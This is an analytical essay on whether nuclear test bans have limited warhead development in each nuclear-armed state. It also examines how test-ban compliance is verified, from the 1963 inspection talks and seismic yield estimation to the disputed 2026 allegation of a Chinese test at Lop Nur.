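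Most of this effort goes into missiles, submarines and aircraft, which no test ban restricts. To judge the bans, one has to look at how far each warhead differs from a design its makers have exploded. A remanufactured warhead is a tested one rebuilt to its old specification. A modified warhead stays within the tested design range, but might have a lower yield, added guidance or parts combined from several tested designs. A new type would depend on physics or performance that none of the country's test explosions covered.

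If supporters of test bans are right, countries should have remanufactured many warheads, modified some and built no new types that a military trusts. If simulation can replace explosions, as some critics believe, at least one country should have built a new type in the past three decades. Official names are not a reliable guide to whether a warhead is new, because a laboratory that wants money may call it new while a government that fears protests may call it an extension of an old one.

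### The United States

American warhead work since 1992 has mostly meant life extension, in which engineers replace a warhead's ageing parts. They may also change some parts, but Pifer (2024), in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, explains that they choose changes that will not reduce reliability or require a nuclear test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has extended the life of the W76, the warhead on most American submarine missiles. In August 2026 it also completed the first unit of a new version of the W76's re-entry body, the shell that protects a warhead on its way down, according to Jamison (2026), in *NNSA, Navy Complete First W76 Mk4B Production Unit*. The W80-4, a rebuilt cruise missile warhead, comes next, and NNSA's *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile* gives the end of fiscal year 2027 as the target for the first one.

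Even copying an old warhead can be difficult. In November 2026 the agency announced that the United States could again make a specialised material for nuclear weapons that it had been unable to produce for 20 years.

Other programmes changed what existing weapons can do. In fiscal year 2020, the Navy received a small number of W76-2 warheads, a low-yield version of the W76, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The B61, the longest-serving American family of nuclear bombs, has gained several variants. The B61-11 burrows into the ground to attack bunkers. The B61-12, which NNSA finished producing in 2024, was the first B61 with precision guidance. The B61-13 is a more powerful bomb based on the B61-12, intended for large areas and some hardened targets. NNSA completed the first B61-13 in 2025, and by September 2026 it had made enough of one major component to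 finish the production run (NNSA, 2026).

These are all modifications within the range of designs already tested. They still matter militarily, because a guided bomb can destroy a target with a smaller explosion than an unguided one needs. Anyone who worries that leaders will find nuclear weapons easier to use therefore has reason to think the ban achieved little. The ban looks more successful as a limit on more advanced nuclear explosives, since the explosive part of each weapon comes from designs the United States tested decades ago.

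The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is harder to classify as a new design or a modification. Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) quotes the Navy calling the warhead and its re-entry body the first such American programme in nearly four decades. The W93 entered engineering development in 2026. Kristensen and Korda expect the first production unit in the mid-2030s and describe the W93 as the first new warhead design the United States will field since the Cold War. But Pifer reports that it draws on designs and parts the United States has already tested, and that NNSA can certify it without an explosive test. If so, it is a modification, though the most ambitious so far.

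The W93 is close to the untested new versions that Garwin warned against in 1997, although its designers have three more decades of experiments and computing to rely on. Nobody will have exploded the complete warhead when it goes to sea, so the Navy will have to trust the laboratories' judgement that the tested parts work together as calculated.

Another programme became public in November 2026, when a Senate committee published a draft budget with about $77 million for a bomb called the B94. In *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, Trevithick (2026) thinks this is probably a bunker-busting bomb that NNSA has been working on since at least 2022. The government has not published the design, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stays within the tested range. The United States is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, but as of January 2026 it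 had not disclosed the missile's warhead.

In 2014 John Foster, the former Livermore director, reportedly urged the laboratories to build prototypes of three weapons: a very low-yield warhead, a ground-penetrating weapon, and one that would disable an enemy's communications with an electromagnetic pulse. The United States has since fielded a low-yield warhead and seems to be developing a new penetrating bomb. No pulse weapon has appeared in public. The National Research Council had listed that kind of weapon among the advanced concepts that need tests above 10 kilotons. Three weapons on one man's list are a small sample, and the military may not have wanted the pulse weapon, but the outcome fits the supporters' account.

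### France and Britain

Before it stopped nuclear testing, France designed its next warheads to be built without further tests. Its 2008 defence white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, says that France could not guarantee identical copies of its old warheads without nuclear testing. It would therefore need replacements that it could not test by exploding them. The designers used the 1995 test series to validate a "robust" concept, meant to keep working despite small differences from the tested version.

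France has developed two warheads since it stopped explosive testing. One arms its air-launched cruise missile, and the French weapons complex calls it the first in the world whose safety and reliability were demonstrated by simulation and laboratory tests. The other was due to enter service on submarine missiles in 2016, reportedly with better reliability and a longer life than the warhead it replaced. Mian counts both as evidence that states can keep developing weapons under a ban. Both are new in name, and France cannot have exploded finished examples, but it had tested the concept behind them, so they are modifications within the tested design range.

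The French case shows how far simulation can go when a government prepares for it. France held a test series specifically to support the later calculations, so the case does not show that simulation can work without explosive tests. The ban also led the designers to aim for a warhead that would tolerate imperfections.

In 2025 France introduced an updated warhead on its M51.3 submarine missile, and it is developing another, the TNA-2, for a hypersonic cruise missile. Engineers have to justify each change with calculations based on test explosions from 30 years ago. Outsiders cannot tell how much the warheads have changed since then or how much uncertainty has built up.

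Britain has published the clearest estimate of what building a warhead without nuclear tests involves. Its Trident Alternatives Review of 2013, which Mian quotes, said it would probably take 17 years to design, develop, certify and produce a thermonuclear warhead for a ballistic missile. This estimate assumed that designers started from a concept they already understood fairly well and that the United States helped with the non-nuclear parts. A cruise missile warhead would take 24 years. The programme would rely on computer models and many trials with conventional explosives instead of nuclear tests. Britain could go faster in a national emergency, but only at high risk.

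The estimate does not show how much time the lack of testing adds, because a small workforce and old factories also slow a programme down. Measuring that would require an estimate for the same warhead with tests allowed. Still, 17 years is a long time for a country that has built thermonuclear weapons since the 1950s.

Britain is developing a warhead called Astraea to replace the one on its submarines. The government announced the replacement in 2020, and Kristensen and Korda think it is unlikely to enter service before the late 2030s, which agrees with the 2013 estimate. Astraea will use a re-entry shell that Britain is developing alongside the American one for the W93. The warhead is probably a modification of a design that Britain or the United States has tested, but the public record is not detailed enough to confirm this. Britain carried out its later tests in Nevada and has no test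 site of its own, so it would need American permission or a new site to resolve any doubts about the warhead with an explosive test.

### Russia and China

Russian officials have made the boldest statements about new warheads. Rady Ilkaev, the scientific director of the weapons laboratory at Sarov, wrote that Russia's work includes creating "new types of nuclear warheads" for new military capabilities. He also wanted to make warheads more effective with better computing, microelectronics and very small mechanical parts. The American commission that reported in 2009 also referred to new Russian warhead designs for battlefield use.

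Neither statement identifies a warhead that goes beyond Soviet test experience. "New types" could mean a new physical principle or an old explosive with modern electronics, and someone in Ilkaev's position has an interest in letting rivals assume the more impressive meaning. Russia also has an active factory complex that can rebuild old warheads. Public evidence suggests that Russian work falls under remanufacture and modification, but this is less certain than in the American or French cases because Russia publishes so little.

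Russia's new delivery systems are easier to see. They include a glider that manoeuvres at hypersonic speed, a nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon, and Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The Russian government says Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025. These systems are new in how they deliver a warhead to its target, whatever warheads they carry.

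Their test records also help explain why militaries distrust untested designs. Burevestnik failed catastrophically several times before its long flight. The Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile, is more than eight years late, and far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded. The engineers who designed both were experienced, had modern computers, and were free to test them. A laboratory working on a radically new warhead under a test ban would have no comparable chance to discover its mistakes.

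China had carried out only 45 tests when it stopped in 1996. Its arsenal has since grown to about 620 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, 20 more than a year earlier. This growth is weak evidence of greater sophistication, but China also now has missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. It added this capability to its DF-5B missile in 2014 and to the DF-41 in 2020.

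*The Project for the CTBT*, from the Arms Control Association, argued that new explosions would allow China to make its warheads small enough to put several on one missile. China has done at least some of this without new explosions. However, Kristensen and Korda write that China had the necessary technology by the early 1980s and chose not to use it for 30 years. The warheads may therefore be ones that China tested before 1996, or similar designs. Pifer makes the narrower prediction that a ban could hinder China from shrinking its warheads enough to carry more on each missile. This may still be correct, since China seems to have put fewer warheads on its missiles than it could have.

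Without seeing the designs, nobody outside China can tell whether its newest warheads are old ones in new missiles. This reading also assumes that China has not tested in secret. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) mentions an allegation that it has.

### India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

India set off five devices in May 1998 and said that one was a thermonuclear weapon with a yield of about 45 kilotons. Foreign seismologists calculated a much smaller yield from the shock waves. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped conduct the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its planned yield and that India should test again. The officials who had run the weapons programme rejected this and said their measurements showed that the device had worked.

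India has not conducted a nuclear test since, so the dispute remains open. Its military can probably rely on its fission weapons, which nobody seriously questions. If Santhanam was right, any thermonuclear warhead India has deployed uses either a corrected design that has never been tested or the same design that failed. More powerful computers alone cannot settle this, because a computer model would have to be checked against the test result, and the two sides disagree about what that result was. India has also improved its missiles. In March 2024 it tested one that reportedly released several warheads, which would need to be fairly light.

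Pakistan had a bomb ready before it exploded one. According to a semi-official history that Mian cites, Pakistani scientists began designing an implosion weapon in 1983 and spent years on "cold tests", which used no uranium or plutonium. By 1995 the air force had concluded that an F-16 could drop the resulting bomb. Pakistan carried out its first explosive tests in May 1998, in response to India's. According to the same history, it set off five boosted devices on 28 May, four of them with low yields, and a sixth device of 18 to 20 kilotons two days later.

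Since then Pakistan has deployed cruise missiles and a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, who had run the nuclear programme, said Pakistan had recently decided to develop a variety of short-range, low-yield weapons. Mian doubts these weapons contain the same explosives as the 1998 devices, because the missiles did not exist then.

How far Pakistan has moved from its tested designs depends partly on the material in its newer warheads. According to the history, the five devices of 28 May used highly enriched uranium, but some analysts think the slim cruise missiles carry plutonium warheads. If so, Pakistan may have changed both the size and the material of its warheads based on very few explosions, perhaps none of which closely resembled the new design. This would be the most serious challenge to the idea that states stay close to designs they have tested.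 But the evidence is indirect and cannot show that the warheads would work.

North Korea never signed the 1996 treaty and tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Some experts put the first explosion at about one kiloton. North Korea described the last as a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile, and most outside estimates put it above 100 kilotons. Supporters of test bans would expect a country to advance this way, through a series of explosions that grew larger. The tests gave North Korea stronger evidence of a high-yield weapon than India has.

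Outsiders can estimate the size of an explosion from its shock waves but cannot determine the bomb's design, so they cannot be sure whether North Korea exploded a true two-stage weapon in 2017, or whether the device was small enough for a missile. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the country had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and is developing both high-yield and low-yield ones. In 2024 it claimed to have tested technology for a missile with multiple warheads, but South Korean officials said the test had failed. If its newer low-yield warheads differ much from those it exploded before 2017, North Korea, like other nuclear states, must judge without a test explosion whether a changed design will work.

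Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 90 warheads and believe it is modernising its missiles, but nothing is publicly known about how its warheads have changed. Nobody has established whether Israel tested a weapon in 1979, so even the starting point for any changes is uncertain. Israel's case shows that a state can be taken seriously as a nuclear power without an acknowledged test, but too little is known about its warheads to judge how advanced untested weapons can become.

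### Does the ban preserve a ranking?

Pifer, a former American diplomat, argues that the United States should ratify the treaty partly because it would lock in an American advantage. The United States conducted about half of the world's tests and probably learned more from each one. When he visited the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in 1988, he saw a shaft about three feet wide. American shafts were typically eight to ten feet wide, which left room for many more instruments. Pifer adds that no other country has a programme equal to stockpile stewardship.

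The record of the states that stopped testing in the 1990s mostly supports his view. The United States can assemble the W93 from a large collection of tested designs and parts. France had fewer tests to draw on and needed a final series to prepare for the ban. India's only thermonuclear test is still disputed. This ranking reflects how much each state knows, though, and its test total is only a rough measure of that. Britain and China each carried out 45 tests, but Britain can also draw on decades of cooperation with the United States.

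North Korea improved its position by testing while others refrained, so a ban can preserve the ranking only among states that observe it. Newcomers could also narrow the gap. The National Research Council wrote in 2012 that cheaper computing and the spread of scientific knowledge were steadily lowering the technical barriers they face. These changes should help them much less with thermonuclear weapons, which they would still have to test.

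The ranking of whole arsenals is much less stable, because a test ban leaves governments free to improve everything around the warhead. A country can therefore become far more dangerous while its warheads stay much the same. By January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It also had the world's largest arsenal of hypersonic gliders, although most of them carry conventional weapons.

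### Stolen and shared designs

A state can also skip some tests by obtaining a design that another country has already tested. The best-documented case is from June 1945, when Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents documents that fully described the American plutonium bomb, including its components and important dimensions.

Even so, the Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949 before relying on it. The historian David Holloway, whom Mian quotes, concluded that Soviet physicists could have built a uranium gun-type bomb by 1951 even if they had never worked out implosion. On that estimate, stealing the implosion design saved about two years in building a first bomb. Theft might have saved more time on a harder design with no simpler alternative.

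Designs have also changed hands more recently. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and 2004, it handed over warhead drawings it had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Press reports traced them to a Chinese bomb tested in the 1960s. If so, Libya had obtained a design that China had already tested, without testing anything itself. But Libya never came close to building the weapon, because it lacked the nuclear material and the skilled people to use the drawings.

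The National Research Council left theft and transfer of weapon designs outside its study, so its conclusions about what newcomers can do without testing apply only to states working alone. It is difficult to know how often designs are stolen or transferred, because both sides have strong reasons to hide it. The known cases involve early fission weapons. There is no public proof that any state has fielded a thermonuclear warhead by copying one, although a stolen thermonuclear design would save the most testing.

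### The end of the Cold War

The United States and Russia stopped testing just as their rivalry ended. They might have introduced few new warheads in the following decades even if testing had remained legal, because they no longer saw much need for them.

The American timing supports this explanation. The government cancelled its last new nuclear bomb of the Cold War, the B90, in September 1991, a year before the final American test. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop developing new types of warhead, according to the Arms Control Association. Later that year Congress passed a moratorium on testing, which Bush signed reluctantly. The decision to stop designing new warheads therefore did not depend on the testing moratorium.

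The Reliable Replacement Warhead of the 2000s was a cautious design with wide margins that would not have needed a nuclear test, so the ban cannot explain why the United States never built it. The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a project to develop a bunker-busting bomb, ended in 2005. Pifer objects to such a weapon because it would spread radioactive fallout and because an enemy could respond by digging deeper, and neither objection concerns testing.

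The French record suggests that the ban was the cause instead. The 2008 white paper gives the lack of testing as the reason for choosing a robust design. France wanted new warheads and built them, but the ban affected which kind. Such evidence can separate the two causes because it records why a government chose one design over another. The most useful evidence would be a military request for a particular new warhead and a laboratory's reply that it could not certify the weapon without a test. If many such exchanges exist, they are probably still secret.

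Test bans do not restrict missiles, so comparing missiles with warheads helps separate the effect of the bans from that of weak demand. If governments had merely lost interest in nuclear weapons, both should have stagnated. In the United States, both largely did. The Minuteman III, a land-based missile first deployed in 1970, will now stay in service until at least 2050. Weak demand therefore explains much of the American record. Russia has been ambitious enough to develop a reactor-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, but it has shown no warhead that clearly goes beyond what the Soviet Union tested. The lack of testing explains that difference more easily than weak demand does, unless Russia is hiding a new type or is satisfied with the warheads it has.

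Demand has now returned in the United States too, while the halt to testing continues, so it is becoming possible to separate the effect of the ban from that of the end of the Cold War. If the B94 and the warheads that follow the W93 also stay close to tested designs, despite large budgets and official urgency, the ban will look like the main restraint. The end of the Cold War will look more important than it does now if laboratories field something well outside their test experience. The W93 is slight evidence for the ban. Its designers had money and political support for something more adventurous but chose tested parts, though they might have done so anyway to save time and reduce risk.

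The table uses Pifer's totals, which count some simultaneous explosions as one test. India and Pakistan each claim to have exploded six devices.

| State | Tests | Last test | Most advanced claim since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | W93 warhead, based on tested designs and parts, in engineering development |
| Russia | 715, all Soviet | October 1990 | "New types" of warhead in development, none publicly identified |
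| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Astraea warhead, due in the late 2030s or early 2040s |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Warhead certified by simulation and laboratory tests; TNA-2 in development |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Missiles with several independently aimed warheads, from 2014 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | Flight test of a missile with several warheads, 2024 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Low-yield warheads for battlefield missiles |
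| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Test of multiple-warhead missile technology, 2024, which South Korea says failed |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Possibly 1979 | None made publicly |

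## Whether violations can be found and whether the restraint lasts

Any judgement about Russian and Chinese warheads since the 1990s assumes that neither country has tested in secret. Outsiders check this mainly with seismometers, which record waves in the ground. Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, where rock hides the flash and can trap the radioactive debris but carries the shock for thousands of kilometres. In 1963 governments could not agree on how to tell these explosions from earthquakes, and in the 1980s they disagreed about how large the explosions were. The current dispute is over whether one very small explosion happened.

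### Three inspections or seven

An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it mostly produces compressional waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and reach a seismometer first. In an earthquake, masses of rock slide past each other and produce stronger sideways and surface waves. Analysts compare these waves to tell explosions from earthquakes, but this is harder for small events because the weaker waves disappear into background noise. In the early 1960s, a small Soviet test could have passed for an earthquake.

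The United States therefore insisted on inspections, and at first asked for about 20 a year. It lowered this to between eight and ten in 1962, after research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look suspicious than officials had feared. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated that this would be enough, but Kennedy replied that Dean had spoken of eight to ten. In February 1963 the Americans lowered their figure to seven.

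Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three on-site inspections a year. In April 1963 he complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor carrying messages between him and Kennedy, that the Americans had made him look foolish, and he would not ask his colleagues for more.

If instruments left 50 Soviet events a year unexplained, three random inspections would cover 6 percent of them and seven would cover 14 percent, so a single secret test would probably escape inspection under either offer. The number of inspections mattered less than whether inspectors could choose the most suspicious events, arrive quickly and search a large enough area. But the Soviet delegation would not discuss those details until the two sides had agreed on the number.

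The number of inspections had become a political issue in both Washington and Moscow. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators already thought seven inspections were too few, while Soviet officials still feared spying. By July the negotiators had dropped inspections and left underground tests out of the treaty. A compromise on five inspections might not have been enough to include underground tests, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected to any ban on tests too small to detect.

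### Turning a seismic reading into a yield

Once analysts know that an event was a nuclear explosion, they can estimate its yield from its magnitude. They measure the compressional waves at each station, correct for distance and depth, and average the results. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so waves from a magnitude 5 event are ten times as large as those from a magnitude 4 event. The National Research Council gives the general formula:

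m = A + B log(Y)

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. Analysts obtain the constants A and B from past explosions of known yield. A depends largely on how well the rock between the explosion and the seismometers carries the waves. B is how quickly the magnitude rises with yield. It would be 1 if every explosion took place at the same depth, but testers set off larger explosions deeper to contain them. A value of 0.75 fits most past tests above about a kiloton well.

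The Soviet Union carried out many of its tests at Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. For that site and for the American one in Nevada, the formulas are:

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log(Y)

Nevada: m = 4.05 + 0.75 log(Y)

The rock beneath Kazakhstan carries compressional waves efficiently, while the hotter, more active region beneath Nevada absorbs more of their energy. The same bomb therefore registers 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan.

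An analyst who overlooks this difference will greatly overestimate the yield of a Soviet test. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, the limit under the 1974 treaty, has a magnitude of 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.18), or about 6.08. Putting that magnitude into the Nevada formula gives a log yield of (6.08 − 4.05) ÷ 0.75, or about 2.71. The estimated yield is then about 510 kilotons, 3.4 times the true one. With Nevada's constants, every Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have looked like a violation.

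Some uncertainty remains even with the right constants. The Council found that magnitudes vary by about 0.1 between kinds of hard rock, even after analysts correct for how well the waves travel. An error of that size could make a 150-kiloton explosion look like anything from 110 to 200 kilotons. A single reading somewhat above the limit was weak evidence of cheating, so analysts had to look at the pattern across many tests.

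### The charges of Soviet cheating

When the two governments began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, American analysts knew the yields of the Nevada tests but had few reliable figures for Soviet ones. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 1974 treaty, and it repeated the charge in later years. It also refused to seek ratification without better verification.

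American officials knew that waves travelled differently from the two sites and had corrected for part of the difference, so their errors were smaller than in the example above. They disagreed with many seismologists about how large the correction should be. Critics of the administration thought that its estimates were still too high and that the Soviet Union was probably keeping to the limit. In 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

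The two governments then agreed that each would measure one of the other's explosions at close range. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test in August 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for a Soviet one in September. Each team placed a cable in the ground near the explosion and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it. From that speed they could estimate the yield without relying on distant seismometers.

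An analyst who has an independent estimate of the yield can rearrange the formula to calculate A = m − 0.75 log(Y) for that site. The analyst can then use this value, from a single well-measured explosion, to correct the yield estimates for many earlier tests there. The Semipalatinsk measurement supported the seismologists who had argued for a large correction, and with that correction the Soviet record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

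In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification rules that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The Soviet Union conducted its last test that October, before the treaty took effect in December, so the Americans never used this right on a Soviet explosion. The United States kept to the limit throughout the years it accused the Soviet Union of breaking it.

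The dispute was also easier to settle than one under a complete ban, because both sides agreed that the explosions had taken place and where, and only the yields were in doubt.

### The meaning of zero

The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size but does not define them. The governments that negotiated it understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). When a uranium or plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows and is called supercritical. If each causes fewer than one, the reaction dies out and is called subcritical.

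Experiments during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 show why governments needed such an understanding. President Eisenhower had stopped American testing, but he secretly allowed the laboratories to run experiments with tiny nuclear yields. Los Alamos conducted 35 of them in 1960 and 1961, mainly to learn whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion in a weapon. Each had a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of conventional explosive. Officials reasoned that experiments this small did not count as weapon tests.

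The same experiments would break the 1996 treaty as its negotiators understood it, because the chain reaction grew, even if only briefly. Their purpose was modest and their yields trivial, but the American government had privately decided what its public promise covered. Another government could do the same today if it accepted the treaty but not the strict definition of zero yield.

A scientist beside the experiment can tell a subcritical reaction from a slightly supercritical one, but the difference can't be detected with a seismometer in another country, because nearly all the energy in both cases comes from conventional explosives. Negotiators could have allowed a few pounds of nuclear yield, but outsiders would have found that limit just as hard to check. Under a zero-yield limit, the laboratories at least know which experiments are forbidden, though a state can still break the rule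 with an experiment that no one else could detect.

### What the monitoring network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO, 2026). They include seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency airborne sound, and stations that collect radioactive particles and gases.

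The National Research Council's 2012 report estimated the smallest underground explosions that seismometers could detect. The figures for the international network assume a 90 percent chance of detection by its main stations as they were in 2007. The last two rows show what the United States could detect in countries of particular concern, excluding its secret capabilities.

| Monitoring | Smallest explosion detected |
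|---|---|
| International network, anywhere in the world | 220 tons where rock carries waves well, 560 tons where it carries them poorly |
| International network, in Asia, Europe and North Africa | 90 tons where rock carries waves well, 220 tons where it carries them poorly |
| Stations within about 1,600 kilometres | About 20 tons |
| Stations at the test site, if governments agree to them | About 5 tons |

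These figures apply only to explosions that nobody has tried to hide, because a state can weaken or disguise a test's signal. For most regions, the CTBTO claims less sensitivity for its network than the Council's figures do. On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said the network could detect explosions down to about 500 tons, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

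Analysts can sometimes detect smaller explosions at a site where states have tested before, because they can search new data for the wave patterns recorded from earlier explosions. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, two researchers at Livermore, wrote in a 2020 report cited by Liang that this method may reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known sites. A state could avoid the comparison by moving to a new site, but it would have to build there without attracting attention.

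Seismometers alone cannot show that a small explosion was nuclear. The best additional evidence is radioactive gas, especially xenon, which can seep through cracks in the rock for weeks or months after a test. Plants that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, and a few times a year the monitoring network detects these releases at levels that would fit a nuclear explosion. Analysts compare the proportions of different xenon isotopes to work out the source. They may have no xenon to measure if the rock traps the gas or the wind carries it away from the stations.

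The organisation collects and shares the data, while each member government decides whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States has its own monitoring system, which the Council considered better than the international one. But much of it is secret, which limits how far American diplomats can use its results to convince others. The international network gives governments that do not trust each other's data a common set to use. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems threatened this work.

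### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had tested a nuclear explosive on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

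Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Independent experts did not immediately agree.

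American officials have put the yield at 10 tons. The Council's formula gives a rough check. Waves travel from Lop Nur about as well as from eastern Kazakhstan, so A is again 4.45. For very small explosions the Council sets B at 1, because testers are unlikely to bury them as deep as the usual formula implies. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 20 tons, or about 5 tons with the usual B of 0.75. So 10 tons is plausible if the explosion was not muffled. But the calculation is valid only if there was an explosion, and it cannot show that there was one. By the Council's rule of thumb, several hundred seismic events of at least this size occur worldwide every day.

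The monitoring organisation did not confirm the charge. It first said that its network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, around the time the Americans had named. Both were far below 500 tons, and the data were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. The published positions are nearly 60 kilometres apart, although locations calculated from such weak signals are imprecise. The single explosion Yeaw described would account for at most one of the two events.

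Other specialists also failed to settle the question:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce. It warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from a Washington research institute, found nothing conclusive in satellite pictures. The public earthquake databases it searched showed no event at the test site that day.
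- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, set out three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network, an event that the organisation's data centre missed, or no event at all.

China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. It urged the five recognised nuclear powers to renew their commitment to a moratorium. China's denial doesn't settle the matter either, since it would deny a secret test whether or not it had conducted one. An explosion is possible but unproven on the public evidence. The United States may have stronger evidence that it cannot publish without revealing how it gathers intelligence.

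If the treaty were in force, a member could ask for an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors would look for xenon and a radioactive form of argon, which loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. Inspections therefore work best within months of a suspected test. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event, when almost none of either gas would have remained. Inspectors could still drill for longer-lived debris if they knew where to drill.

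### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, so they include every country that then seemed able to build a bomb. Under this rule, the ban does not bind any listed state until its rivals on the list have also ratified, but any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect. India objected in 1996 to being listed and has never signed.

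Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty had 178 ratifications in February 2026, and Tonga has since added another (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*). But Tonga is not one of the 44, and the treaty cannot enter into force until all of them have ratified.

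Until the treaty takes effect, the ban depends on national moratoria and signatories' obligations. The Arms Control Association says that all signatories are already legally bound to respect the treaty's central purpose. But they cannot yet demand an inspection, and a government can end its own moratorium whenever it likes.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023. President Putin said this put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. The practical effect was small, but this was the first time a nuclear power had withdrawn its ratification. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations, and said it would test only if the United States did.

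President Trump followed similar reasoning when he ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries on 30 October 2025. He gave the order to the Department of War, which, as Lewis and Stein pointed out, does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, and its secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing that autumn, according to Lederer. The Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

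More than a year after Trump's order, the United States has not announced a nuclear explosion. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) describes this as an effort to get better at detecting small nuclear tests.

In May 2026 the United States joined France and Britain in proposing that the five recognised nuclear powers discuss how to monitor tests "of any yield". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have also been talking quietly about China's arsenal and the alleged test. CNN reported in October that the Americans had discussed mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied making that offer.

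That same month the American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw told an audience there that the monitoring system could not verify a strict limit of zero. He is right that it can't, but even he acknowledged that all five nuclear powers had agreed on what zero meant. In November, Trump met the Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. In early December 2026, testing remained suspended and the treaty was no closer to taking effect.

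### Small suspicions and open breaches

The restraint has survived several large and undisputed explosions. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and the five recognised powers did not respond with tests of their own. None of the three countries that tested had signed the treaty, so they broke a norm but no legal promise. The explosions were easy to detect, and other governments could agree on what had happened and impose sanctions.

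An earlier moratorium, by contrast, ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union was the main American rival, and its tests might have changed the balance between them, which North Korea's tests could not do. Who breaks a moratorium therefore seems to matter more than the size of the explosion, and an American government might react more strongly to a 10-ton Chinese test at Lop Nur than to a 100-kiloton test in North Korea.

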